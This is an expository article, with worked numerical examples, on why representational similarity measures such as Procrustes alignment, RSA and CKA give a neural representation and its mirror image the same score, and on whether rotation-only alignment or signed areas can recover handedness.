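# Why common measures of representational similarity cannot tell a structure from its mirror image

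## Comparing internal representations, and two ways a mirror image can arise

Representational similarity measures statistically compare the internal states of two systems that respond to the same things, such as two artificial neural networks, or a network and a brain. They can also compare a system's internal states with a space that people have drawn up independently, such as a wheel of colours arranged by how alike they look, or a map of cities. Three widely used measures are orthogonal Procrustes alignment, representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA). Each takes two sets of responses and returns a number for how well their geometries match.

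All three methods give a geometry and its mirror image the same score when each is compared with the same target. This often doesn't matter, but some of the spaces that researchers look for inside networks have meaningful directions, such as east and west, and a network that swapped them would give wrong answers about the world. Whether a similarity score would reveal the error depends on how the mirror image arose.

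### Activation matrices and dissimilarity matrices

An artificial neural network consists of layers of units, and each unit computes a single number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. Recording one layer's activations for a list of stimuli (photographs, words, names of places) gives a table with one row per stimulus and one column per unit, called the activation matrix and written R below. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of comparison methods, defines a layer's representation as this matrix. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes such a table geometrically, with each unit as an axis of a space and each stimulus as a point in it.

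A toy layer with two units is enough to illustrate most of what follows. Suppose the stimuli are the names of three buildings in a small town, and the layer's activations are (−1, 0) for "station", (2, 0) for "hospital" and (0, 1) for "church". Plotted, the three points form a map of the town in kilometres, with the station to the west, the hospital to the east and the church to the north.

Real layers are much wider, and the order of their columns is arbitrary, so column 1 of one network has no particular relation to column 1 of another. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) pointed out that shuffling the units within a layer, and their outgoing connections to match, produces an equivalent network. To find out whether some reordering would line the columns up, they trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random starting points. The layers had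 between 96 and 4,096 units, and the networks reached almost the same accuracy, from 58.65% to 58.84%. For each unit in one network, they looked for the most strongly correlated unit in another. In the first layer, these correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so some units had a close counterpart and others had none. They also found groups of units that covered the same low-dimensional subspace in different networks but along different axes.

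Between a network and a brain the difficulty is worse, because the measurements are not even of the same kind. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, the paper that introduced RSA, described the problem of matching the units of a model to the channels of a brain recording, which may be single cells or voxels (the small volumes into which a brain scan divides the tissue). Similar problems arise between two people and between two species. Their proposal was to stop comparing the activity patterns themselves. For each system the researcher computes how far apart the responses to every pair of stimuli lie, and collects these distances in a table, the dissimilarity matrix. For the toy layer it looks like this:

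| | Station | Hospital | Church |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station | 0 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Hospital | 3 | 0 | 2.24 |
| Church | 1.41 | 2.24 | 0 |

The rows and columns of the distance matrix both stand for stimuli, not units. A layer of 4,096 units and a patch of cortex with 200 voxels therefore yield tables of the same size if both received the same stimuli, and the researcher can correlate the two tables entry by entry. Kriegeskorte and Kievit call this the "representational dissimilarity trick". Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021) write in *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* that the distance matrix "abstracts from the roles of individual neurons". The matrix is designed to do this, but the same abstraction causes the problem with mirror images.

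In 1970, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued for comparing the relations among internal representations with the relations among the objects they represent, rather than looking for a likeness between each object and its representation. They called a match between the two sets of relations a second-order isomorphism. They suggested that a person's internal representation of a square need not be square, but should have a closer functional relation to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. *The topology of representational geometry* traces RSA to this idea and reports that the 2008 paper has been cited more than 3,300 times.

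*Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists*, an introduction for researchers new to RSA, explains the method using the layouts of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo. The two differ enormously in area, but cities of different sizes can have the same layout. RSA could not distinguish a correct street plan of São Paulo from its mirror image, because the distances between points are exactly the same in both.

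A third table, the Gram matrix, holds the inner products between the responses to every pair of stimuli. To get the inner product of two rows of R, multiply them column by column and add up the results; in matrix notation the whole table is RRᵀ, where Rᵀ is R with rows and columns interchanged. For the station and the hospital this gives (−1)(2) + (0)(0) = −2. The inner product of a row with itself is its squared length, here 1 for the station and 4 for the hospital. Distances follow from these numbers. Writing G for the Gram matrix, the squared distance between stimuli i and k is

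d²ᵢₖ = Gᵢᵢ − 2Gᵢₖ + Gₖₖ,

a relation that *Representational models* gives with an added division by the number of channels. For the station and the hospital it yields 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, hence a distance of 3. Inner products depend on where the zero point lies and distances do not, so researchers often centre the activations first, subtracting from each column its mean.

### Rotation, reflection and handedness

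An isometry is a transformation that leaves all distances unchanged. Shifts, rotations, reflections and any sequence of them are isometries, but stretching is not.

The three buildings form a scalene triangle, one whose sides all differ in length. The route from station to hospital to church runs anticlockwise, however the triangle is slid or turned in the plane. In the mirror image the same route runs clockwise, although every side has kept its length. The triangle and its mirror image therefore differ in handedness. A figure has handedness if no combination of shifts and rotations within its space turns it into its mirror image. An isosceles triangle has no handedness unless its corners are labelled. A pair of gloves is the familiar example in three dimensions. The left glove has the same measurements as the right one, finger for finger, but no amount of turning makes it fit the right hand.

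Rotating or reflecting a representation about the zero point means multiplying its activation matrix by an orthogonal matrix Q, one for which QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The determinant of an orthogonal matrix of any size is +1 if the transformation is a rotation and −1 if it includes a reflection. For a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc. A quarter turn, for example, has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and its determinant is +1. The matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (0, 1) has determinant −1. It exchanges left and right by reversing the sign of the activation matrix's first column and leaving the second unchanged.

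The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which swaps two columns, also has determinant −1. Listing two units in the opposite order therefore reflects the activation space, and Li and colleagues had described this kind of reordering as leaving a network equivalent. Klabunde and colleagues count reorderings of the units among the orthogonal transformations, along with rotations and reflections. A score that does not depend on the order of the columns must be unchanged by at least some reflections.

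Papers do not always make clear that the Procrustes mapping can include a reflection. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that a high Procrustes score means that one set of responses, once "rotated and reflected", nearly coincides with the other. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the same mapping as "an orthogonal rotation", which a newcomer could easily misread as excluding mirror images.

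Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, use a classical result from linear algebra that if two sets of vectors have the same Gram matrix, an orthogonal transformation maps one set onto the other. The Gram matrix therefore determines the arrangement of the points except for a rotation or reflection of the whole set.

### A map turned over and a map with exchanged names

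There are two ways to get a town map that has the station in the east and the hospital in the west.

One way to mirror the map is to print it on a transparent sheet and turn the sheet over. Each building's name moves with the building. This is an axis flip, a reflection of the activation space in which every stimulus keeps its label. In the toy layer, it reverses the sign of the first unit's activations, so the new activation matrix is RQ, where Q is the left–right reflection given above.

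The other way is to leave the sheet in place and swap the words "station" and "hospital". This is a label swap, in which each stimulus trades places with its mirror partner. The points on the paper don't move, but the response that belonged to "station" now belongs to "hospital". A label swap exchanges rows of the response table R, giving PR, where P is a matrix that reorders the stimuli. An axis flip acts on the columns instead.

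| | Original map | After the axis flip | After the label swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Hospital | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Church | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Distance station–hospital | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Distance station–church | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Distance hospital–church | 2.24 | 2.24 | 1.41 |

The axis flip changes no distances in this or any other town. Schütt and colleagues require any measure for comparing two dissimilarity matrices to be maximal when the matrices are identical, so by that standard a flipped map must receive the maximum score. The label swap does change two of the three distances here, so a distance-based score could in principle detect it, but only in a paired comparison, where the researcher specifies which item in one space corresponds to which item in the other. The swap changes these distances only because the town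 is lopsided. If the hospital were one kilometre from the centre instead of two, swapping the names would leave all three distances unchanged, and the flip and the swap would produce the same table.

How the two operations affect a network's behaviour depends on the later layers. Suppose that a later layer works out how far east a building lies by multiplying the first unit's activation by +1. After an axis flip, that weight gives wrong answers, but changing it to −1 corrects them all. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth point out that adjusting the next layer's weights can always undo a rotation, and the same is true of a reflection. A network whose internal map and later weights are both flipped therefore behaves exactly like the original. In the label swap, the later weight stays at +1, and the network now wrongly places the station two kilometres east and the hospital one kilometre west. The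 activation matrix does not contain the later weight, so nobody can tell from it alone whether the network's answers are right.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth make a closely related distinction between orthogonal transformations of the responses and transformations that relabel which stimulus evokes which response. The relabellings they study follow a symmetry of the stimuli. Their simplest example is a ring of directions covered by four units, each of which responds to half of the ring and most strongly at its own preferred direction. They present four stimuli spaced 90 degrees apart. If the preferred directions coincide with the stimuli, each stimulus activates a single unit, and the inner product between neighbouring stimuli is 0. If all the preferred directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two units, and that inner product rises to 0.5. A suitably adjusted linear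 readout recovers the direction perfectly in both cases. The rotation therefore changes the Gram matrix considerably but leaves the code just as useful, whereas a label swap that preserves every distance makes the readout's answers wrong.

Their proof that such codes are equally useful covers only tasks that respect the symmetry, meaning tasks in which no direction has a special role. It does not cover telling a traveller which way to walk to the hospital, naming a colour, or saying which of two cities lies further west. Yet researchers have this kind of content in mind when they compare a representation with a perceptual, spatial or conceptual space. Kriegeskorte and Kievit, for instance, cite Brouwer and Heeger's brain-imaging finding that responses to colours reflect perceptual colour space in visual area V4 but not in V1. When someone reports a match of this sort for a model, the score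 might have been the same if the map had been mirrored, the names exchanged, or both.

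## How Procrustes, RSA and CKA discard reflections

An orthogonal matrix Q satisfies QQᵀ = I whether its determinant is +1 or −1. In RSA and CKA, this identity cancels an axis flip before the two systems are compared. Procrustes alignment instead searches for the orthogonal matrix that best maps one set of points onto the other, and this matrix can undo a reflection as well as a rotation.

Let X and Y be the activation matrices of two systems. Their rows stand for the same n stimuli in the same order, and their columns are centred.

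### The cancellation in RSA and CKA

Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, write RSA as

RSA(X, Y) = ρ(D_X, D_Y),

where D_X and D_Y list the distances between all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of stimuli. The symbol ρ usually stands for Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the distances from smallest to largest. The researcher chooses which distance to use. For Euclidean distance, write xᵢ for row i of X and multiply every row by Q:

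‖xᵢQ − xₖQ‖² = (xᵢ − xₖ)QQᵀ(xᵢ − xₖ)ᵀ = ‖xᵢ − xₖ‖².

A reflection leaves every distance unchanged, so the correlation between the two lists of distances stays the same. The same reasoning applies to measures that use only the order of the distances. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proves this for two such measures and gives a counterexample in which stretching the space unevenly changes the order.

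CKA starts from the Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way of comparing network layers. Its linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = tr(KL) / √(tr(K²) tr(L²)).

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Here tr(KL) amounts to multiplying the two Gram matrices entry by entry and adding up the products. The denominator makes the score independent of the overall size of the activations. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, interprets the result as the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices, with 1 for a perfect match. Replacing X by XQ gives

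(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ,

so K does not change, and neither does the score. A label swap generally does change K.

Kornblith and colleagues also give an equivalent formula that uses the columns:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In this form, reversing the sign of a unit in X reverses the sign of a column of YᵀX, and the squaring then removes the difference. They also tested a nonlinear version of CKA, which replaces each inner product with a bell-shaped function of the Euclidean distance between two responses. Since it depends on X only through distances, it is unchanged by reflections as well.

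### The fitting step in Procrustes

Procrustes alignment finds the orthogonal matrix Q that minimizes ‖XQ − Y‖². If X and Y have different widths, the researcher first pads the narrower one with zero columns or reduces both to a common width. Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that much of the mathematical literature on shape restricts Q to rotations. Their own version, like most work on neural networks, also allows reflections.

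Expanding the square gives

‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY),

because ‖XQ‖ = ‖X‖. Only the last term depends on Q, so the best Q is the one that makes tr(QᵀXᵀY) largest. To find it, take the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ. U and V are orthogonal matrices, and Σ is a diagonal matrix whose entries, the singular values σᵢ, are never negative. The trace of a product stays the same when the last factor moves to the front, which gives

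tr(QᵀUΣVᵀ) = tr(ΣZ) = Σσᵢzᵢᵢ, with Z = VᵀQᵀU.

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices and therefore orthogonal itself, so none of its diagonal entries zᵢᵢ can exceed 1. The sum is largest when they all equal 1, which means Z = I and hence Q = UVᵀ. The squared residual is then

‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2Σσᵢ.

Williams and colleagues give this proof for the case in which Y is transformed and X is fixed, and credit the solution to Schönemann. The best matrix is then the transpose, VUᵀ. They derive this correctly in their proof but write UVᵀ in the statement of their lemma.

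Reflecting X with an orthogonal matrix F of determinant −1 changes the matrix to decompose to (XF)ᵀY = (FᵀU)ΣVᵀ. Because FᵀU is still orthogonal, this is again a singular value decomposition, with the same singular values. The best alignment becomes FᵀUVᵀ, which first undoes F and then applies the old alignment. The residual stays the same because it depends only on the sizes of the two activation matrices and on the singular values, none of which the reflection changes.

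### A triangle and its mirror image

Suppose two units respond to three stimuli A, B and C with activations (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 1). An axis flip of the first unit gives the mirror image (0, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1). The triangle is scalene, so it has handedness. Centring subtracts (1, 1/3) from the first triangle and (−1, 1/3) from the second:

| Stimulus | X (original) | Y (mirror image) |
|---|---|---|
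| A | (−1, −1/3) | (1, −1/3) |
| B | (2, −1/3) | (−2, −1/3) |
| C | (−1, 2/3) | (1, 2/3) |

For RSA, the distances are AB = 3, AC = 1 and BC = √10 ≈ 3.16 in both triangles. The two lists are identical, so their correlation is 1.

For CKA, both Gram matrices are one ninth of the matrix with rows (10, −17, 7), (−17, 37, −20) and (7, −20, 13), so the score is again 1. In the column formula, XᵀX has rows (6, −1) and (−1, 2/3), while YᵀX has rows (−6, 1) and (−1, 2/3). The two differ only in the signs of the first row, and the formula squares the entries, so the sum is 346/9 for both.

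For Procrustes, XᵀY has rows (−6, −1) and (1, 2/3). Its singular values are about 6.18 and 0.49, which sum to exactly 20/3. Since ‖X‖² and ‖Y‖² are also 20/3 each, the squared residual is 20/3 + 20/3 − 40/3 = 0. The best alignment is the matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (0, 1), which is the axis flip.

The scores also agree when the match is imperfect. Let T be a third triangle with a shorter base, (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), and compare both the original and its mirror image with it:

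| | X with Y | X with T | Y with T |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (Spearman) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Procrustes, squared residual | 0 | 0.643 | 0.643 |

T faces the same way as X, but none of the three measures rates T as closer to X than to Y. RSA even gives T a perfect score despite its different shape, because T's three distances are in the same order as X's.

### What the Gram matrix keeps and the score loses

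The Gram matrix itself contains far more than these scores suggest. By the classical result mentioned earlier, two centred activation matrices of equal width with the same Gram matrix satisfy Y = XQ for some orthogonal Q. The Procrustes formula gives a short proof. Suppose XXᵀ = YYᵀ. Then

(XᵀY)(XᵀY)ᵀ = XᵀYYᵀX = XᵀXXᵀX = (XᵀX)².

The singular values of XᵀY are therefore the eigenvalues of XᵀX, which sum to tr(XᵀX) = ‖X‖². X and Y also have the same norm, because ‖Y‖² = tr(YYᵀ) = tr(XXᵀ) = ‖X‖². The squared residual is then ‖X‖² + ‖X‖² − 2‖X‖² = 0, so the best alignment maps X exactly onto Y.

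A full Gram matrix thus loses only orientation, and so does a full table of Euclidean distances. If D² is the table of squared distances and H = I − 11ᵀ/n (with 1 a column of n ones), the centred Gram matrix is −½HD²H.

This result covers only the stimuli that the researcher presented. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that matching Gram matrices on a finite set of stimuli do not guarantee that the same Q relates the responses to other stimuli. The same Q would relate them if every response to an untested stimulus were a weighted sum of the responses to the tested ones, with the same weights in both systems. Networks with nonlinear units need not satisfy this condition.

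Reducing two Gram matrices to one score loses much more than orientation. With 100 stimuli there are 4,950 distances per system, and the two sets of distances can disagree in many different ways and still give a CKA of 0.8. Measures with the same invariances can therefore rank the same networks differently. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues, 2023) compared language models of about 7 billion parameters using four measures, all unaffected by orthogonal transformations and overall scale. The measures' results had an average rank correlation of only 0.35 on a test of commonsense reasoning and 0.65 on a programming test.

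A score also needs a baseline, because unrelated representations do not score zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows that the chance level of CKA rises with the width of the layers relative to the number of stimuli. It proposes shuffling the rows of one activation matrix many times and comparing the real score with the shuffled ones. This corrects for width, but it cannot reveal a mirror image, because flipping an axis changes neither the real score nor the shuffled ones.

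### Correlation distance, CCA and regression

Unlike RSA with Euclidean distance, RSA with correlation distance is not invariant to every orthogonal transformation. Correlation distance is 1 minus the correlation between two response patterns, calculated across units. The calculation subtracts each pattern's mean over the units, which is equivalent to multiplying X on the right by C = I − 11ᵀ/p, where p is the number of units and 1 is now a column of p ones. The inner products become XCXᵀ, and after an orthogonal transformation Q they become XQCQᵀXᵀ. The two agree for every X only if QCQᵀ = C, which requires Q to map the all-ones vector to itself or its negative.

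For example, with three units, the patterns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a correlation of −0.5 and so a correlation distance of 1.5. Reversing the sign of the first unit is a reflection that changes the first pattern to (−1, 0, 0), the correlation to 0.5 and the distance to 0.5. Exchanging the first two units is also a reflection, but it leaves the distance at 1.5. Many rotations change the distance too. A change in correlation distance therefore shows only that the transformation has moved the all-ones direction, not that it has reversed handedness.

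Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and least-squares regression discard more than CKA does. CCA finds the weighted sums of units in each system that correlate most strongly across systems. Williams and colleagues show that it is equivalent to Procrustes alignment after whitening, which rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance. CCA therefore gives the same result after any invertible linear map, including uneven stretching and shearing. According to Kornblith and colleagues' table of invariances, regression that predicts X from Y gives the same fit after any invertible linear map of Y, but only after orthogonal maps and uniform scaling of X. Reflecting either X or Y therefore leaves the fit unchanged. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* lists CCA alongside CKA and RSA as invariant to orthogonal transformations and uniform scaling,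 which is true but understates how much CCA discards.

In the triangle example, each centred column is a list of three numbers that add up to zero, and any two independent lists of this kind can be combined to produce all the others. CCA therefore gives a perfect score to any two triangles whose corners don't lie on a line, however different their shapes. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that an index unaffected by invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between layers that have at least as many units as there are stimuli, provided their activation matrices have full rank.

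Some measures change under rotation, but this doesn't make them sensitive to mirror images. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* lists one of these, projection-weighted CCA, which averages the canonical correlations with weights that depend on the individual units. Each weight is a sum of absolute inner products with the units' columns, so reversing a unit's sign has no effect. *Geometric Stability* (2026) describes a score that compares the dissimilarity matrices computed from two halves of the units. In its example with four stimuli and four units, a rotation leaves XXᵀ unchanged but changes the score from 1/2 to 1/6. But the distances within each half depend on the cosine of the angle between patterns, and reversing one unit's sign in every pattern changes none of those cosines, so the score stays the same.

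### Why researchers wanted the invariance

The usual argument for discarding reflections is that the next layer's weights can undo them, as in the town-map example. The weights can in fact undo multiplication by any invertible matrix A. Suppose the layer computes f(X) = s(XW + b), where W holds its weights, b is a constant and s is some nonlinear function. If X is replaced with XA, changing the weights to A⁻¹W leaves the output the same, because XAA⁻¹W = XW. A low similarity score between the two networks would therefore reflect a difference that has no effect on what they do.

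On its own, this argument would favour CCA over CKA. Kornblith and colleagues give several reasons for limiting the invariance to orthogonal matrices. One is their result about wide layers. Another is that gradient descent learns directions with large variance first, so training depends on how strongly the activations vary in each direction. Networks trained from different random starting points also develop similar directions of large variance, and a measure that discarded variance would miss this agreement. Orthogonal transformations preserve variance. If the initial weights come from a distribution that favours no direction, applying a fixed orthogonal transformation to the activations leaves the distribution of possible training runs unchanged.

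None of these arguments depends on the determinant of Q, so they support invariance to reflections as much as to rotations. Kornblith and colleagues also point out that the order of the units is arbitrary, so a measure should be invariant to reordering them, and some reorderings are reflections.

How well the argument applies depends on which part of the network is measured. Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues compared language models at the layer just before the output. They argue that individual units there have no special meaning, because applying the same rotation to all the weight matrices that write into that layer would rotate the representation arbitrarily. The orthogonal transformations they allow explicitly include reflections.

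Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, give a reason why individual units can matter elsewhere. Many networks apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, creating a kink where the unit's input crosses zero. If a rotation mixes the units before the ReLU, the kinks move, and a linear step afterwards generally cannot move them back. They prove that if two networks' activations are related by a linear map plus a constant shift at two successive layers, the units whose kinks affect the task must match one to one. For sufficiently hard tasks, these could be most of the units.

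Yamins and Nayebi's theorem is a good reason to doubt that every rotation is harmless, but it does not distinguish a layer from its mirror image. The matching it establishes allows units to be reordered and, for ReLU units, rescaled by any nonzero factor. That factor can be negative, so a unit in one network may correspond to the negative of a unit in the other.

Other 2026 papers treat the invariance as a basic requirement and usually describe it in terms of rotations. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, call invariance to rotations "a fundamental desideratum of any similarity measure", although their formulas let Q be any orthogonal matrix. They developed a new measure because CKA and RSA can miss differences in how networks bend and stretch the space of inputs. The measure compares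 networks through the product JᵀJ, where J is the matrix of derivatives that describes how the activations respond to small changes in the input. A reflection turns J into QJ, and (QJ)ᵀ(QJ) = JᵀJ, so the new measure discards reflections by the same cancellation as CKA.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also consider rotation invariance a reasonable requirement, but they object that Gram-based measures can be too strict. In their ring example, a 45-degree shift leaves the code just as useful but lowers the CKA between the two versions to about 0.82. Reversing the sign of one unit would leave the CKA at 1.

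Khaous and Wisniewski accept the invariance but point out that, without coordinates, the result depends entirely on which items the researcher compares and how they are grouped. They tested this on vowels in fifteen languages, where acoustic measurements supply an independent map of how the vowels should be arranged. The effect of interest was a difference of 0.0545 between the RSA scores of trained speech models and simple sound features when each was compared with that map. Changing which vowels were compared, but not how many, moved this difference by 0.146 on average. The map's two axes track the height of the tongue and how far back it lies, but an RSA score computed from distances on the map would be the same if front and back vowels swapped sides.

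## Why allowing only rotations does not restore handedness

Procrustes alignment can match a triangle to its mirror image because Q may have determinant −1. Allowing only rotations, as most work on shape does, prevents this match in a layer of two units, but not in a layer of three or more. The framework of Williams and colleagues would permit this restriction. They prove that the smallest distance ‖X − YT‖ is a proper metric whenever the permitted isometries T form a group, meaning that the set includes the identity, the inverse of each member and the result of applying any two members in turn. Rotations meet that condition.

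### The rotation-only solution and its cost

Wolfgang Kabsch published the solution in a crystallography journal in 1976, and Shinji Umeyama published his version in 1991. *Camera Pose Revisited* (2026) uses the solution to find the position and direction of a camera, which can turn but cannot become its mirror image.

As before, let XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, with singular values σ₁ ≥ … ≥ σₚ, where p is the number of units. The best fit maximizes Σσᵢzᵢᵢ, where Z = VᵀQᵀU. Allowing only rotations requires det Q = 1, so det Z = det U · det V. When this product is +1, Z = I is still allowed and the restriction does not change the fit. When it is −1, the best Z is diagonal, with −1 in the last place and ones elsewhere. The sum then falls from Σσᵢ to Σσᵢ − 2σₚ. The squared residual is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² minus twice this sum, so it rises by 4σₚ.

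Lawrence, Bernal and Witzgall (2019) prove in *A Purely Algebraic Justification of the Kabsch-Umeyama Algorithm* that no other rotation does better. If det Z = −1, then det(Z + I) = det(Z) det(I + Zᵀ) = −det(Z + I), so det(Z + I) = 0 and Z reverses some direction. That direction contributes −γ to the sum, where γ is a weighted average of the singular values, and the remaining directions contribute at most Σσᵢ − γ. The total is therefore at most Σσᵢ − 2γ. Since γ is at least the smallest singular value, σₚ, the total cannot exceed Σσᵢ − 2σₚ.

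For the triangle and its mirror image, XᵀY has determinant −3 and singular values of about 6.18 and 0.49. The product of det U and det V is therefore −1, and allowing only rotations raises the squared residual from 0 to 4 × 0.485 ≈ 1.94. The best rotation, about 159 degrees clockwise, brings corner B to within 0.06 of its partner but puts A near C's partner and C near A's.

When Y is an exact mirror image of X, σₚ is the sum of the squared coordinates of the points along the direction in which they are least spread out. The best rotation matches every other direction perfectly and reverses this one, so a point with coordinate h along this direction ends up at −h, which adds (2h)² = 4h² to the squared residual.

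### Turning a flat map over through a spare dimension

Adding a third unit that stays at zero for all three stimuli leaves the distances unchanged, but the singular values become 6.18, 0.49 and 0. Forbidding reflections therefore adds 4 × 0 = 0 to the mismatch. The rotation that achieves this is the diagonal matrix with entries −1, 1 and −1. It reverses the first unit, as the axis flip did, and also reverses the third, which makes its determinant +1. Similarly, turning over a transparent map on a table is a half turn in three dimensions that reflects the map within the plane of the table.

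The table gives the squared residuals, including those for T, the triangle with the shorter base that faces the same way as X:

| | Reflections allowed | Rotations only, two units | Rotations only, three units |
|---|---|---|---|
| X with Y | 0 | 1.94 | 0 |
| X with T | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Y with T | 0.643 | 2.55 | 0.643 |

With two units, rotation-only alignment correctly places T closer to X than to Y. Adding a third unit that carries no information makes T equally close to both.

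A rotation can turn a set of points into its mirror image whenever the points leave at least one direction of the activation space unused. Reversing that direction does not move the points, and combining it with any reflection of them gives a rotation, because the two determinants of −1 multiply to +1. In the same way, a left glove could be rotated through a fourth dimension to fit the right hand. By the definition of handedness used here, a two-dimensional map in a 4,096-dimensional space therefore has no handedness of its own.

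Experiments on wide layers often have too few stimuli for the activations to span every direction. After centring, n stimuli span at most n − 1 dimensions, so a layer of 4,096 units needs at least 4,097 stimuli before σₚ can differ from zero. When two networks have different widths, padding the narrower activation matrix with zero columns also makes σₚ zero.

Collecting more stimuli does not solve the problem. If the points fill all 4,096 dimensions, the best rotation can still match a reversed east–west axis perfectly by reversing the direction with the least variation instead. The remaining error depends on how much the activations vary in that direction, which may be unrelated to the map. This error is also the same for every reflection of X, including harmless ones. Listing the triangle's two units in the opposite order gives an error of 1.94, the same as reversing the first unit. A rotation-only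 score would therefore depend on the arbitrary order of the units.

Another option is to reduce both activation matrices to two principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. The map then fills its space, so a rotation can no longer turn it into its mirror image. However, the sign of each component is arbitrary, and reversing one component mirrors the map. Two programs can therefore return mirror-image maps from the same activations.

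*Procrustes Analysis with Deformations* (2022) deals with a similar ambiguity. Its method computes a reference shape from a set of shapes, but reversing any coordinate of the reference gives an equally good solution. To find out whether the reference is mirrored, the method aligns it with one of the original shapes, allowing reflections, and checks the determinant of the alignment matrix. If it is −1, reversing one coordinate corrects the reference. This works because the original shapes have coordinates in a space of the same dimension and, by assumption, none of them is a mirror image of another. The same check cannot be used on a map extracted from 4,096 units, because there is no original two-dimensional version to compare it with.

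Rotation-only alignment would also miss some errors in a space that the points fill completely. A half turn of the town map swaps east with west and north with south, but its determinant is +1, so the alignment can undo it and the measure does not count it as an error.

### Signed areas and volumes

The sign of a determinant distinguishes a shape from its mirror image when the space has a fixed orientation. For a triangle, let E be the matrix whose rows are the edges from A to B and from A to C. These rows are (3, 0) and (0, 1) in the original triangle, so det E = 3, and (−3, 0) and (0, 1) in the mirror image, so det E = −3. Half the determinant is the triangle's signed area, which is positive if A to B to C runs anticlockwise and negative if it runs clockwise. Since det(EQ) = det E · det Q, a rotation (det Q = 1) preserves the sign and a reflection (det Q = −1) reverses it. In three dimensions,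 the determinant of the three edges from one corner of a tetrahedron is six times its signed volume.

The Gram matrix of the edges determines the size of the triangle's area but not its sign, because det(EEᵀ) = (det E)². The sign is the triangle's handedness. In the example, EEᵀ has rows (9, 0) and (0, 1) and determinant 9, so det E could be 3 or −3.

Signed areas also explain when the rotation-only solution needs its correction. For n stimuli in a plane,

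det(XᵀY) = (1/n) Σ det(Eₓ) det(Eᵧ),

where the sum runs over all sets of three stimuli, and Eₓ and Eᵧ hold the edges of the corresponding triangles in the two maps. For a single triangle this gives 3 × (−3) / 3 = −3, as before. Triangles that run the same way round in both maps contribute positive terms, and the others contribute negative terms. The correction applies when the negative terms outweigh the positive ones.

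In a layer of 4,096 units, E has two rows and 4,096 columns, so it is not square and has no determinant. To calculate a signed area, the researcher first has to choose two directions in the activation space and decide which comes first. Swapping them, or reversing one of them, changes the sign of every area on the map. The choice cannot affect whether two triangles on the same map have the same orientation, which the distances already determine. The distances do not determine the orientation of the map as a whole, and a signed area does so only if something else fixes the two directions and their order.

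### Measures tied to individual units

Some measures avoid the cancellation because they are not invariant to most orthogonal transformations. The strictest comparison that Williams and colleagues describe allows only a reordering of the units. It uses the permutation matrix Π that minimizes ‖X − YΠ‖, which pairs each unit in one network with exactly one unit in the other. Finding the best pairing is a standard combinatorial optimization problem, and the computing time grows with the cube of the number of units.

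This distance can be large for a mirror image, but it can also be large for a rotated copy. The table compares the triangle X with three transformed copies of itself:

| Transformation of X | Determinant | Squared distance after the best reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two units | −1 | 0 |
| Half turn | +1 | 9.33 |
| Reverse the first unit | −1 | 13.33 |

The first and last transformations are both reflections, but the first or last one gives a distance of zero while the other gives a larger distance than the half turn. A nonzero distance therefore shows that reordering the units cannot make the two activation matrices identical, but not whether their geometries differ in handedness.

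The split-feature score in *Geometric Stability* also depends on the individual units. It is the rank correlation between the dissimilarity matrices of two halves of the units, averaged over all possible divisions. In the paper's four-unit example, units 1 and 3 both respond with (2, 2, −2, −2) across the stimuli, and units 2 and 4 both respond with (1, −1, 1, −1). Two of the three ways to divide the units into pairs put one unit of each kind in each half, which gives a correlation of 1. The third separates the kinds, which gives a correlation of −1/2. The score is therefore (1 + 1 − 1/2)/3 = 1/2.

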